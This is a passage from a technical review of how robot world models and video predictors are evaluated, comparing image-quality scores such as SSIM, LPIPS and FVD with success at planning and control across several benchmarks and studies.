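To measure visual realism, Motamed and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of real and generated videos of each experiment and asked it to identify the generated one. Sora's videos were the hardest to identify, with Gemini choosing correctly 55.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The correlation between realism and physics score was −0.46 and not statistically significant (p = 0.249). With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant, so the experiment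 could not have reliably detected a moderate relationship. Sora also cut to new camera angles despite instructions to keep the camera still, which lowers the overlaps regardless of how accurate the physics is.

Those scores are now history. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and tested six newer models, including Sora 2, Wan 2.2 and a version of Cosmos 3. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong text descriptions, and 59 contained motion that was not part of the physical effect, such as that of rotating equipment. The researchers corrected both problems and introduced a new score for each video:

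score = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_k / r_k)]

Here v is the model's value, r is the value for the second real take, and the sum covers the three overlaps. The original score combined all experiments before dividing, which gave less weight to experiments whose two real takes overlapped little. MSE lowered that score only slightly, by about 1 to 3 points out of 100 for the 2025 models. In the new version MSE makes up a quarter of the score, so the weaknesses of pixel error affect it more.

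The corrections changed the order of the six newer models considerably. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original and corrected evaluations was 0.46, so about a quarter of the pairs of models switched order. A lead of a few points on the original benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model models physics better.

### Objects in a robot's grasp

One failure specific to predicted robot videos is that the object vanishes while the robot is carrying it. In *Frozen Flows Forget*, Chen and colleagues found that low pixel error went with little motion. They also tracked the object by searching each frame for the patch that looked most like it. The object moved smoothly in the real videos but never moved in the original model's predictions.

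Retraining the model with losses on its latent states alone made the object jump in the predicted video. Three steps accounted for 68 percent of its movement, and it moved 36 pixels in a single step. In one rollout, the object was missing from frames 28 to 40, when the robot should have been carrying it, and reappeared only in the basket. Because the model receives the goal image as input, it can show the object in the right final place without predicting how it got there.

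To detect such jumps without a tracker, the researchers calculated

concentration = (pixel change in the three largest steps) / (pixel change in all steps)

Perfectly even motion over 64 steps would give 3/64, or 0.047. The real videos averaged 0.093, and two models retrained on latent states scored 0.345 and 0.173. With added losses on the decoded frames, the values were 0.145 and 0.225, so the timing improved in one pair of training runs and got worse in the other.

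Image scores and motion measurements can also agree, as they did for another model in the same study. SimVP, an ordinary video predictor trained on the same robot data, had a PSNR of 23.4 dB, compared with at most 19.8 dB for the main method, and its predicted motion was also better. The concentration of that motion was 0.095, against 0.101 in the matching real videos, and the amount of motion it predicted for each demonstration had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the real amount.

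The tracked object positions in *GroundedDream* show a similar agreement. Before the method's additional training, its world model misplaced the target object by an average of 9.02 pixels over 240 predicted frames of 256 by 256 pixels. The training, which uses a second network to compare generated and real trajectories under the same actions, reduced the error to 5.47 pixels. LPIPS also improved, from 0.103 to 0.061.

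In a comparison with an earlier model, Ctrl-World, LPIPS did reflect a real difference that the average position error missed. Ctrl-World had a worse LPIPS than the untrained version (0.134 against 0.103) but almost the same position error (9.03 against 9.02 pixels). It was also worse at ranking successful action sequences above failed ones, ordering a random pair correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the untrained version. An error of a few pixels can determine whether a gripper holds an object, and averaging over 240 frames can hide it.

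### Image scores as auxiliary measures

*DexWM-Bench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests six world models of robots with multi-fingered hands. It lists PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and two other visual scores only as "auxiliary references". Its main results cover whether the commanded arm or finger moves, whether objects follow the right paths and end in the right state, and whether a robot can carry out the plan shown in a generated video.

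FastWAM, one of the six models, had the best PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores and the best object trajectory score, 0.534 out of 1. But in these tests it received no robot actions and predicted from only the starting image and the task instruction. That may be enough to score well when recordings of the same task look alike. When a separate program turned the generated videos into robot commands, FastWAM's videos led to success in 31.5 percent of simulated trials, compared with 61.5 percent for a model called IRASim.

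To test the response to commands directly, the researchers edited recordings so that only one arm or one finger moved. Three of the four models that accept robot actions moved the correct arm at least 98 percent of the time. Cosmos 3 did so 48 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent a model would get by always moving the same arm. In one task it moved the right arm when commanded to move the left, because the right arm always moved first in the training recordings. Cosmos 3 nevertheless had one of the best scores for drawing anatomically possible hands. None of the four models moved the correct finger more than 30 percent of the time.

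### When the tracker is wrong

Trackers make errors even on clean video. In Unity's own videos of the bottle, only 44 to 50 percent of the tracked region was liquid. The rest was glass, reflections and background visible through the glass. This error affects the area measurements more than the tilt measurements, which use only the upper edge of the mask.

Generated videos are even harder to measure. Hu and colleagues counted a clip as measurable only if the liquid's area was between half and twice its area in the reference, because outline errors matter more for small objects. This ruled out 15 of the 40 clips, 8 from Project Genie and 7 from HY-WorldPlay. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the seven HY-WorldPlay clips narrowly missed it, with ratios between 0.48 and 0.5. The averages in the table above include all 40 clips.

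The most useful remedy is to run the whole procedure on the reference video too and treat the resulting error as a floor. In a garden scene, the estimated depths of objects in the Unity reference video were wrong by up to 222 percent. The models' depth errors in that scene ranged from 33 to 170 percent, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

Evaluators also need a rule for frames in which the tracker can't find the object. If they leave those frames out, a model can score higher by making the object vanish. *DexWM-Bench* gives each missing point a score of zero and includes it in the average.

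### When several outcomes are possible

A generated video can be physically correct and still differ from the one recorded outcome. In Unity's domino scene, small changes in a ball's starting state determine whether it topples a platform, clips one of the platform's legs or rolls straight into the dominoes. A model that gets the starting state slightly wrong could predict a physically valid sequence that looks very different from the reference.

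Repeating an experiment shows how much real recordings of it differ. In Physics-IQ, two real takes of the same experiment had an average spatial overlap of 0.678, and the benchmark uses that value, not 1, as the standard for a perfect model. Two takes are enough to estimate small random variation. If an experiment can end in several distinct ways, the evaluator needs many recordings and many model predictions to check that the model predicts each outcome about as often as it occurs.

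### Quantities that stay constant because nothing moves

A frozen video of the bottle has no area variation or area drift, so it would do well on both measures. The same problem affects any test of a conserved quantity, since a ball that never moves also has constant energy. Concentration can also mislead, because faint, even flicker in a nearly still video would give a low value, which suggests smooth motion.

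The remedy is to report total motion beside each measure of constancy, as Chen and colleagues do. On 100 demonstrations, the run with the best concentration produced only 29 percent of the total motion in the real videos. Its movements were fairly well timed but far too small.

Total motion can also be too high, because flicker and invented movement add to it. A test in which nothing should move can detect this. In one of the four bottle sequences, the bottle stands still, yet the tilt of the liquid differed from the simulator's by an average of 5.1 degrees for Project Genie and 6.4 degrees for HY-WorldPlay.

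### Judges that reward plausible videos

Some properties, such as whether a robot completed a task, are hard to measure with a tracker, so many benchmarks use a language model that can view images to judge the video. These judges can score videos too high. Hu and colleagues had a language model and three people rate how well videos matched their text descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unity's own videos got similar ratings, 0.92 from the judge and 0.90 from the people. HY-WorldPlay got 0.78 from the judge and 0.52 from the people, and Matrix-Game 3.0 got 0.73 and 0.51. The judge ranked the models almost as the people did, but it scored the weaker ones much closer to Unity's videos.

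One remedy is to hide the expected answer from the judge and include videos in which nothing happens. In the finger tests of *DexWM-Bench*, the judge has to name the finger that moved without being given the command or told that a finger should move. Some of the videos contain no finger command, which tests whether the judge reports movements that did not occur. The judge also needs enough frames. In Unity's domino videos, a judge given four frames per question answered every question correctly for 53 percent of the videos, compared with 87 percent when given eight.

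For a robot's own body, a fixed calculation can replace the judge. Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, use the fact that the rigid parts of a robot cannot change length. They trained a network on real videos to estimate the three-dimensional position P of each joint, and calculate

rigidity error = largest value over all parts of | ‖P_a − P_b‖ − L_ab |

where L_ab is the known length of the part between joints a and b. They divide the result by a value that 95 percent of real videos stay below, and combine it with a similar measure of sudden jerks. This identified physically impossible videos in better agreement with human labels than the best language-model judge, by 25.8 percent in relative terms. The comparison may favour the calculation somewhat, because the researchers used human labels to set its threshold. It also covers only the robot, so it cannot detect a vanished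 object, and a robot that never moves would pass.

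## Comparing image scores with success at control

Image scores are far easier to obtain than results from trials with a planner or a robot. If both ranked models in the same order, an engineer could choose a model for control by its image score and skip the trials. Several studies have measured both on the same models. Their results differ between tasks, and sometimes between groups of models within one study.

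### Training a model for one purpose and using it for another

The best-known early study didn't use images at all. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained dynamics models on true states and pointed out that training and planning pursue different goals. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded next states become as probable as possible:

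maximise Σ log p(s_next | s, a)

The planner then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward r in the model:

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)]

The training objective does not include the reward, so an error in a state the controller never needs counts as much as an equal error at the moment that determines whether the task succeeds.

The researchers trained 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared each model's likelihood score on recorded data with the average reward a planner earned with it over ten trials. On recordings of a skilled controller, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with a lot of scatter. On recordings that covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. The score's usefulness, like that of latent rollout consistency, depended on which recordings were used.

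They also looked for a model that would score well but control badly. They started with a CartPole model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The resulting model had a reward of 98 and a slightly higher likelihood. Its planned actions were much like the original's except around one peak at step 25. This shows that a good prediction score doesn't guarantee good control, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. In ordinary CartPole training, the reward peaked at a very different point from the prediction score, which matters for choosing a checkpoint.

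A year earlier, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2019) had raised a similar doubt about image scores in *Action-conditioned Benchmarking of Robotic Video Prediction Models*. They argued that a robot can only use predicted frames to choose an action if the frames show the action's effect. To test this, they ran five video models on footage of a robot arm pushing objects at random. For each model, they trained a small network to infer from two consecutive predicted frames how far the gripper had moved. They report that models with high perceptual scores could do poorly on this test.

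Inferring actions is still quite different from control. Each network also learned from its own model's predictions, so a model that always moved the gripper half as far as commanded could get a perfect score.

### Planning with predicted video

Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, measured success at control directly. Their benchmark has 310 versions of 11 simulated robot tasks, such as pushing a cube across a table or pressing a button, and keeps everything fixed except the video model. The planner receives two recent frames and a picture of the goal. It samples many action sequences, uses the model to predict ten frames for each, and favours sequences whose predicted frames look most like the goal. It measures this similarity by MSE for the table tasks, and for the desk tasks it also uses a classifier that detects success. It replans after every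 action.

The researchers trained three versions each of two video models, FitVid and SVG′. One version used only squared pixel error as its training loss, and the other two added LPIPS at weights of 1 and 10. The table shows two of the desk tasks, pushing an upright block off the desk and opening a sliding door.

| Model and training loss | Block: FVD | Block: SSIM | Block: success | Slide: FVD | Slide: SSIM | Slide: success |
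|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid, squared error | 20.5 | 0.944 | 50% | 15.1 | 0.958 | 38% |
| FitVid, LPIPS weight 1 | 9.8 | 0.933 | 75% | 10.2 | 0.949 | 36% |
| FitVid, LPIPS weight 10 | 7.3 | 0.928 | 83% | 9.8 | 0.936 | 13% |
| SVG′, squared error | 18.3 | 0.913 | 47% | 22.5 | 0.906 | 58% |
| SVG′, LPIPS weight 1 | 11.0 | 0.909 | 68% | 4.9 | 0.897 | 10% |
| SVG′, LPIPS weight 10 | 18.9 | 0.904 | 20% | 22.6 | 0.882 | 10% |

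On the block task, FVD predicted success well. The same three models ranked highest on both, in the same order, and the rank correlation across all six models was 0.83. On the slide task, the model with by far the best FVD succeeded in only 10 percent of trials, and the most successful model had the second-worst FVD.

SSIM showed the opposite pattern, ranking the versions of each model consistently with their success on the slide task. On the block task, it ranked FitVid's three versions in the exact reverse order of their success. An engineer who had checked either score on only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other task.

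Tian and colleagues illustrate the failure on the slide with a model that predicts a sharp, realistic video in which the slide moves by itself. In this model's predictions, the goal comes closer whatever the robot does, so a planner has little basis for choosing to push.

On the table tasks, FitVid with an LPIPS weight of 10 had a better FVD than FitVid with squared error alone (24.3 against 30.7), but its success rate was 35 percent, compared with 65 percent. SSIM and LPIPS both worsened along with the success rate. However, both scores were also worse for the architecture that succeeded more often. With squared error alone, SVG′ had a lower SSIM than FitVid (0.827 against 0.878) and a worse LPIPS, but it succeeded in 80 percent of trials.

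Even a correct ranking can be hard to use, because a tiny difference in image score can accompany a large difference in success. On a task of pressing a red button, increasing FitVid's LPIPS weight from 1 to 10 reduced its SSIM only from 0.975 to 0.973, but its success rate fell from 82 to 32 percent.

The case study covers only six models per task, all of them fairly good. Its planner also compares pixels, which may be one reason heavy LPIPS training hurt performance on most tasks. The researchers accept that existing scores can indicate general prediction quality, and they offer their benchmark as an addition.

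### One dynamics model with nine encoders

When models differ in architecture, data and training, any of these could explain a difference in their success at control. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied only how the model represents images. All the models learned from BridgeV2, which contains about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm, and all used the same design of dynamics model, a diffusion transformer. It turns random noise into the next latent state in ten steps, using earlier frames and the robot's actions.

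The encoders came from other projects and stayed frozen. Three are reconstruction encoders (VAE, VA-VAE and Cosmos), trained mainly to compress images so that a decoder could redraw them. The other three (V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2) are semantic encoders, which come from systems for understanding images and video. The researchers used each semantic encoder both in full and in a compressed form, which makes nine models. They then trained larger versions of every model except the one using VA-VAE.

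They measured each model in three ways:

- Visual fidelity covers SSIM, LPIPS, FID, FVD and other scores on the predicted frames of 1,000 test episodes.
- Planning and policy performance has two main tests. In one, OpenVLA, an existing robot policy that chooses actions from camera images, acts inside the world model for 50 steps. It attempts 20 tasks eight times each, and two language models that can view images judge whether it succeeded. The other test is action recovery. It takes a real transition and searches for the action whose predicted latent state comes closest to the encoded real one. The error is the distance from the action the robot really took.
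- Latent quality measures what probes can read from the latent states, including the robot's actions and whether an episode succeeded.

The table gives results for the small and then the large version of each model, without the compressed encoders. The standard error of each success rate is 3 to 4 percentage points.

| Encoder | SSIM | FVD | Success | Action error, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
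| VAE | 0.688 / 0.729 | 6.8 / 3.5 | 16.9% / 35.0% | 0.111 / 0.120 |
| VA-VAE | 0.633 / – | 8.5 / – | 17.5% / – | 0.097 / – |
| Cosmos | 0.608 / 0.657 | 8.2 / 6.5 | 24.4% / 40.6% | 0.112 / 0.132 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.725 / 0.741 | 5.5 / 5.4 | 34.4% / 35.0% | 0.084 / 0.093 |
| Web-DINO | 0.722 / 0.729 | 6.7 / 6.0 | 21.2% / 32.5% | 0.090 / 0.087 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.713 / 0.730 | 6.9 / 6.7 | 32.5% / 35.6% | 0.082 / 0.088 |

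Nilaksh and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity alone is not enough for choosing a world model. The three small models with reconstruction encoders give this limited support. Their order by SSIM is the reverse of their order by success, but VAE and VA-VAE are less than one point apart in success, and even Cosmos's 7.5-point lead over VAE is less than twice its standard error.

Together, the nine small models show the opposite pattern. The rank correlations below, calculated from the published scores, are positive when better images went with more success. The first row is for reconstructing frames that the encoder had received.

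| Image score | Nine small models | Eight large models |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, redrawn frames | 0.13 | −0.47 |
| SSIM, predicted frames | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| LPIPS, predicted frames | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| FVD, predicted frames | 0.73 | 0.14 |

How well an encoder redraws real frames was the least informative measure. The VAE redraws them with a PSNR of 34.1 dB, about 5 dB higher than V-JEPA 2.1. When the small models predicted the frames, PSNR was 17.4 dB with the VAE and 18.1 dB with V-JEPA 2.1, so the encoder that redrew images best did not give the best predictions.

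For the small models, all three scores on predicted frames would have been a useful guide to success at control, although with nine models a correlation has to be at least about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Most of the agreement between the scores and success comes from the gap between the two kinds of encoder. The semantic encoders had better SSIM than all three reconstruction encoders and usually more success. Among the six models with semantic encoders, the correlation between SSIM and success drops to 0.49.

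That gap almost disappears among the large models. Their success rates all lie between 32.5 and 40.6 percent, with errors of about 4 points, so the differences are mostly too small to rank the models reliably, and one model can change the correlation. Cosmos has the lowest SSIM and the highest success rate, and leaving it out raises the correlation between SSIM and success from 0.12 to 0.70.

### Success inside a model

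The success rates in that study come from OpenVLA acting in predicted video, and the study does not compare them with the policy's success on a real robot. The comparison matters because a policy sometimes fails, and a faithful model has to reproduce those failures. A model that lets objects jump into the gripper would raise the policy's success rate and get a better score because of its error.

*GroundedDream* shows that this bias occurs in practice. It ran several versions of a robot policy both in world models and in a simulator. Two of the world models, including Ctrl-World, systematically overestimated success, most of all for the weaker policies, which made the weak and strong policies look more alike than they were.

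Disagreement between the judges adds more uncertainty. Nilaksh and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if both judges agreed, which reduces false positives but doesn't show which judge is right. With the large model that used compressed Web-DINO, one judge found that the policy had folded a cloth correctly in all eight trials, while the other found that it had done so in none. With compressed SigLIP 2, one judge counted eight successes at pouring almonds into a pot and the other counted two.

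Judges can be reliable on clearer videos. *WorldGym* (2025) tested GPT-4o on real and simulated videos with known outcomes, and the model rarely mistook a failure for a success. Predicted video is harder to judge because an object may be half-formed or may merge with the gripper.

The probes give evidence that doesn't depend on these judges. Nilaksh and colleagues trained a classifier on real episodes with known outcomes, then applied it to the latent states the models predicted for such episodes. Among the small models, it was right 82.3 percent of the time with SigLIP 2 and 71.6 percent with the VAE. Part of this gap comes from the encoders themselves, because the classifier was also more accurate on SigLIP 2's encodings of real frames (90.3 percent, against 83.5 percent for the VAE's).

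### The same redrawing error with different predictions

If reconstruction quality is a poor guide to prediction, two encoders could reconstruct frames equally well and still lead to different world models. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested this in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*. They took an existing autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together, and trained it further on BridgeV2. One version was trained only to reconstruct frames. Another was also trained so that a small network could predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. They stopped training each version when it reached the same reconstruction error, then trained the same type of diffusion world model on each.

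The model with predictable latent states had 14 percent lower pixel error on videos from other robot setups, 10 percent lower at the end of long rollouts, and 3 percent lower on ordinary test videos. Reconstruction error could not have revealed these differences because it was the same for both autoencoders. But the predictable version needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach the target, so some of its advantage could come from longer training.

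A second experiment gave every autoencoder 80,000 updates and added a test of usefulness for control. Three robot policies acted inside each world model on 17 tasks, and a language model judged their success. Scardecchia and Yang calculated the correlation between these success rates and the real ones across policies and tasks. A world model that shows every policy succeeding would have a high raw success rate but no correlation with the real results.

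Some versions had a decoder that also received an earlier frame, so the latent state did not need to store everything in the scene. One of these was also trained with an inverse dynamics objective, which requires the robot's action to be recoverable from two consecutive latent states. The researchers ran each world model with ten denoising steps per prediction and again with two, which takes less compute but is less accurate.

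| Decoder and training | LPIPS, ten steps | LPIPS, two steps | Correlation with real success, ten steps | Correlation, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no further training | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary, reconstruction | 0.194 | 0.232 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Earlier frame, reconstruction | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Earlier frame, with inverse dynamics | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
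| Earlier frame, with latent prediction | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With ten steps, the models' correlations with real success are too close to distinguish, given standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10. The differences are clearer with two steps. The two models with additional objectives had the best LPIPS and by far the highest correlations, so in this case the image score did separate the useful models from the others.

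But LPIPS is misleading for comparing the third row with the second, because the new decoder improved the pictures without making the model better at evaluating policies. With two steps, the model with the new decoder had an LPIPS of 0.198, almost the same as the 0.194 of the ordinary version with ten steps, but its correlation with real success was 0.15, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary version. This is probably because the decoder can copy the still background from the earlier frame, which improves most of the picture even if the latent state has the robot or the object in the wrong place.

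These correlations come from one training run per model. Another run might change the order of the two best models but is less likely to close a gap as large as the one between 0.15 and 0.51.

### Large differences and small ones

Other results fit better with the idea that good images indicate a useful model. The additional training in *GroundedDream* improved image scores, the ranking of action sequences and control together. When a robot policy learned by trial and error inside the improved model, its average success in a simulator rose from 53.3 to 90.0 percent. On four tasks with a real robot, success was 12 percentage points higher after practice in the improved model than after practice in the original one.

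The study's main comparison reports LPIPS from the front camera for eight world models, along with how often each model ranks a successful action sequence above a failed one. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.87, so LPIPS appears at first to be an excellent guide to how well a model ranks action sequences.

Four of the eight models account for this. Three are versions of GroundedDream, which did best on both measures, and the fourth is Ctrl-World, which did worst on both. The other four are the original model and three versions trained with Self Forcing, a method that trains a video model on its own rollouts to match the videos of a teacher model. These four ranked pairs correctly 68.5 to 71.2 percent of the time, and among them LPIPS was almost unrelated to ranking accuracy. Self Forcing cut FID roughly in half, from 20.2 to between 10.5 and 11.5, but all three versions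 ranked action sequences slightly less accurately than the original model.

Among the nine small models with different encoders, image scores again separated groups that were far apart in quality but were little help in comparing models of similar quality. This limits their use, because engineers often have to choose between similar models, such as two versions of the same design.

A model can have much worse image scores than another and still rank more pairs correctly. The second network in GroundedDream's training normally works with the features of V-JEPA 2. In one experiment, the latent states of an image autoencoder replaced these features. The resulting model had a worse FVD (195, compared with 78 for the original model) and worse FID, LPIPS and SSIM, but it ranked 79.3 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 71.2 percent for the original.

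One explanation is that success at control often depends on predicting a few pixels accurately, such as those where the gripper meets the object. Training can improve predictions of these pixels while predictions of the background get worse, or the reverse.

### Controllers that look at the pictures

How much image quality matters also depends on how the controller uses the world model. OpenVLA chooses each action from a predicted frame, so an error in the frame can change that action and all later ones. If the model shows an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp, the policy may try to carry an object it isn't holding. Tian and colleagues' planner also depends on predicted frames, because it compares them with a goal image. PlaNet's planner never decodes its latent states, so a bad decoder wouldn't affect its planning.

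Nilaksh and colleagues tested both kinds of use on the same models. When they enlarged the dynamics model for the VAE, its FVD improved from 6.8 to 3.5 and its LPIPS from 0.218 to 0.168. OpenVLA's success rate inside the model rose from 16.9 to 35.0 percent, about the same as with V-JEPA 2.1. They attribute this to the better images, which are easier for the policy to interpret.

Action recovery doesn't use the decoder, and the larger model didn't improve it for the VAE. The error was 0.111 with the small model and 0.120 with the large one, a difference within the margin of error. The large VAE model had the best FID and FVD of all eight models, but its action error was higher than that of every model with a semantic encoder. The classifier's accuracy on the VAE models' predicted latent states fell slightly, from 71.6 percent with the small model to 68.5 percent with the large one.

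Action recovery is easier than planning because the search starts at the correct action, so the error measures how far the model moves the search away from it. A planner has to find the correct action, and it usually looks for actions that lead to a distant goal rather than the next frame. Still, the test shows that a model's images can improve a great deal without its latent states becoming more useful for choosing actions.

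The opposite happened when the researchers trained four of the small models further on recordings from three cameras. These recordings cover fewer episodes, and the predicted video got worse for all four models. The VAE's FVD rose from 6.8 to 12.9, but its action error fell from 0.111 to 0.047, the lowest of the four, possibly because movement that is hard to see from one camera is obvious from another. The three-camera version may well be the better model for a planner that works on latent states, despite its worse FVD.

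Given such differences, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* that the test should match the model's intended use. They accept visual quality as a primary measure for models that generate video, and acknowledge that in some settings it may correlate strongly with usefulness for control. For models that evaluate policies, they consider ranking the policies correctly more important. For planning, they look at whether the predictions respond to different actions and reach the right outcome after many steps. They also warn that many models look good when they start from a real history but deteriorate sharply once a policy acts on the frames they generate. An image score from an open-loop rollout can miss this because the actions are recorded and don't change in response to errors in the generated frames.

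## Finding the prediction errors that change decisions

A planner has to choose which of several actions leads to the best outcome. An error that shifts every predicted outcome equally may not change its choice, but a much smaller error at one decisive moment can. Average scores combine both kinds of error, whether they compare pixels or latent states. Two methods from October 2026 separate them. One compares many action sequences from the same starting state, and the other replaces individual steps of a predicted video with real ones.

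### Splitting the error into a shift and action differences

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) restore a simulator to the same state many times and run a different action sequence each time. For each of the K sequences, they compare the model's predicted final latent state, p_j, with the one the encoder produces from the real images, z_j. The error is e_j = p_j − z_j, and its average over the sequences is ē = p̄ − z̄, where p̄ and z̄ are the average predicted and real outcomes.

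Each error is the average error plus a deviation from it, so

‖e_j‖² = ‖ē‖² + 2⟨ē, e_j − ē⟩ + ‖e_j − ē‖²

Averaging over the sequences removes the middle term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

(1/K) Σ‖e_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² comes from the shift, the error that all sequences share. The remaining term is the error in the action differences, which are the differences between each outcome and the average.

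Suppose an agent on a line can take one of two actions. Action 1 moves it to −1, and action 2 moves it to +1. The goal is at 10, so action 2 is better. Model A predicts 2 for action 1 and 4 for action 2, and model B predicts 0 for both.

| Model | Predictions | Squared error | From the shift | From action differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

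If the planner minimises the squared distance to the goal, it correctly chooses action 2 with model A, which predicts squared distances of 64 for action 1 and 36 for action 2. Model B predicts 100 for both, so the planner cannot choose between them, although B has one ninth of A's error.

A shift is not always harmless. If the goal is at +1, action 2 reaches it exactly, but model A gives a cost of 1 for action 1 and 9 for action 2, so the planner makes the wrong choice. Min and colleagues show that a shift d = p̄ − z̄ changes the difference in cost between sequences i and j by

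2⟨d, p_i − p_j⟩

In the example, this is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 in favour of action 1, wherever the goal is. Action 2 has a true advantage of 40 when the goal is at 10, and the shift reduces it to 28. When the goal is at +1, action 2's true advantage is 4, and the shift turns it into a disadvantage of 8. In a latent space with many dimensions, even a large shift leaves the ranking unchanged if it is perpendicular to the differences between the predictions.

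*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as a displaced goal. With model A, the planner acts as if the goal were at −2 instead of +1, and action 1 does end closer to −2.

### Correcting one part at a time

Min and colleagues tested four models (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on each of four simulated tasks, for a total of 16 model-task pairs. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), Reacher, and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). Each task had 256 starting states, and each state had 300 action sequences of 25 simulation steps. The researchers used the same sequences for all four models, taking them from the last round of a cross-entropy search with LeWorldModel.

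The researchers then corrected the predictions in two ways. The first removed the shift but kept the model's action differences, and the second kept the shift but replaced the model's action differences with the real ones. After each correction, they ranked the 300 sequences by latent distance to the goal and compared this ranking with the physical distances. They also calculated the average physical error of the top 30 sequences.

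The shift accounted for most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 pairs. In six of those 14, correcting only the action differences gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shift, even though it left more squared error. Three of the six were PreJEPA models, two were DreamerV3 and one was DINO-WM. The other pairs were inconclusive on at least one comparison, and none clearly favoured correcting the shift.

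An earlier sample of 64 starting states shows how large the mismatch can be. These are the results for DINO-WM on Reacher, with physical error in units of 0.05 radians:

| Correction | Squared error removed | Rank correlation with physical error | Physical error of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.633 | 1.265 |
| Shift only | 92.4% | 0.635 | 1.406 |
| Action differences only | 7.6% | 0.836 | 0.906 |
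| Both | 100% | 0.700 | 1.406 |

Removing 92 percent of the error hardly changed the ranking. Correcting both the shift and the action differences, which amounts to perfect prediction, gave a worse ranking than correcting the action differences alone. This can happen because latent distance to the goal is only a proxy for physical distance, and here the shift seems to have made it a better proxy.

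The comparison favors the action differences, because correcting them uses all 300 real outcomes, while correcting the shift uses only their average. It therefore doesn't show which error would be easier to reduce by training. The size of the shift also depends on the sequences used. When Min and colleagues used a different set of four sequences per state, the action differences made up most of the error in 15 of 16 pairs. Sequences from the end of a search are probably more alike, which limits the errors in their differences.

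LeWorldModel gave the opposite result on PushT and Reacher, where correcting the shift led to a smaller final error than correcting the action differences. This came from a separate experiment in which the researchers averaged the 30 top-ranked sequences and ran the averaged sequence in the simulator. Averaging did not cause this difference, because the 30 individual sequences already tended to show it. The two experiments used different models and starting states, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The formula for the effect of a shift doesn't explain it either. Among the 16 pairs, the alignment between the shift and the predicted differences did not distinguish the six from the rest.

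On Cube, latent distance had almost no rank correlation with physical error (between −0.04 and 0.04), even when the researchers replaced every prediction with the encoded real outcome. Better predictions cannot fix this, because the problem is in the encoder or in the way the planner measures distance to the goal. With LeWorldModel, the same replacement raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT and from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, so prediction error caused much of the poor ranking on those two tasks.

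LeWorldModel nevertheless completed about 64 percent of its closed-loop trials on Cube. The latent distance may help reject bad sequences early in the search and fail only at the end, when the remaining sequences are similar.

### Why squared error rewards small differences

Training on squared error can make a model underestimate the effects of actions. Let g be the total size of the predicted action differences relative to the real ones, and let c be the cosine between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The error in the action differences, divided by their true squared size, is

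Q = 1 + g² − 2gc = (1 − c²) + (g − c)²

For a fixed direction with c above zero, Q is lowest when g = c. A model that is unsure which way an action will move an object can therefore lower its error by predicting less movement, much as it can lower its pixel error by predicting a blurred image.

DreamerV3's predicted differences on PushT were almost exactly the right size (g = 1.003), but their cosine was only 0.332, so Q was 1.34. Shrinking them to a third of their size would lower Q to 0.89 without improving their direction. Predicting no differences, as model B does, would also lower Q, to 1.

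Min and colleagues observed this shrinkage when they trained LeWorldModel further on squared error. On PushT, after 100 simulation steps, g fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear change in direction.

But smaller differences don't always hurt planning. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) trained versions of LeWorldModel with a penalty on bends in the latent path. On Cube, the penalty reduced the squared response to actions by 83 percent, and closed-loop success rose from 76.7 to 87.3 percent. On PushT, a weaker penalty reduced the squared response by 52 percent, and success fell from 94.7 to 54.7 percent. The penalty also changed the encoder, so these results don't isolate the effect of reducing the response. In frozen models, rescaling part of the action response changed which sequences the planner selected and how often it succeeded,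 and the effects varied by task.

### From better differences to better control

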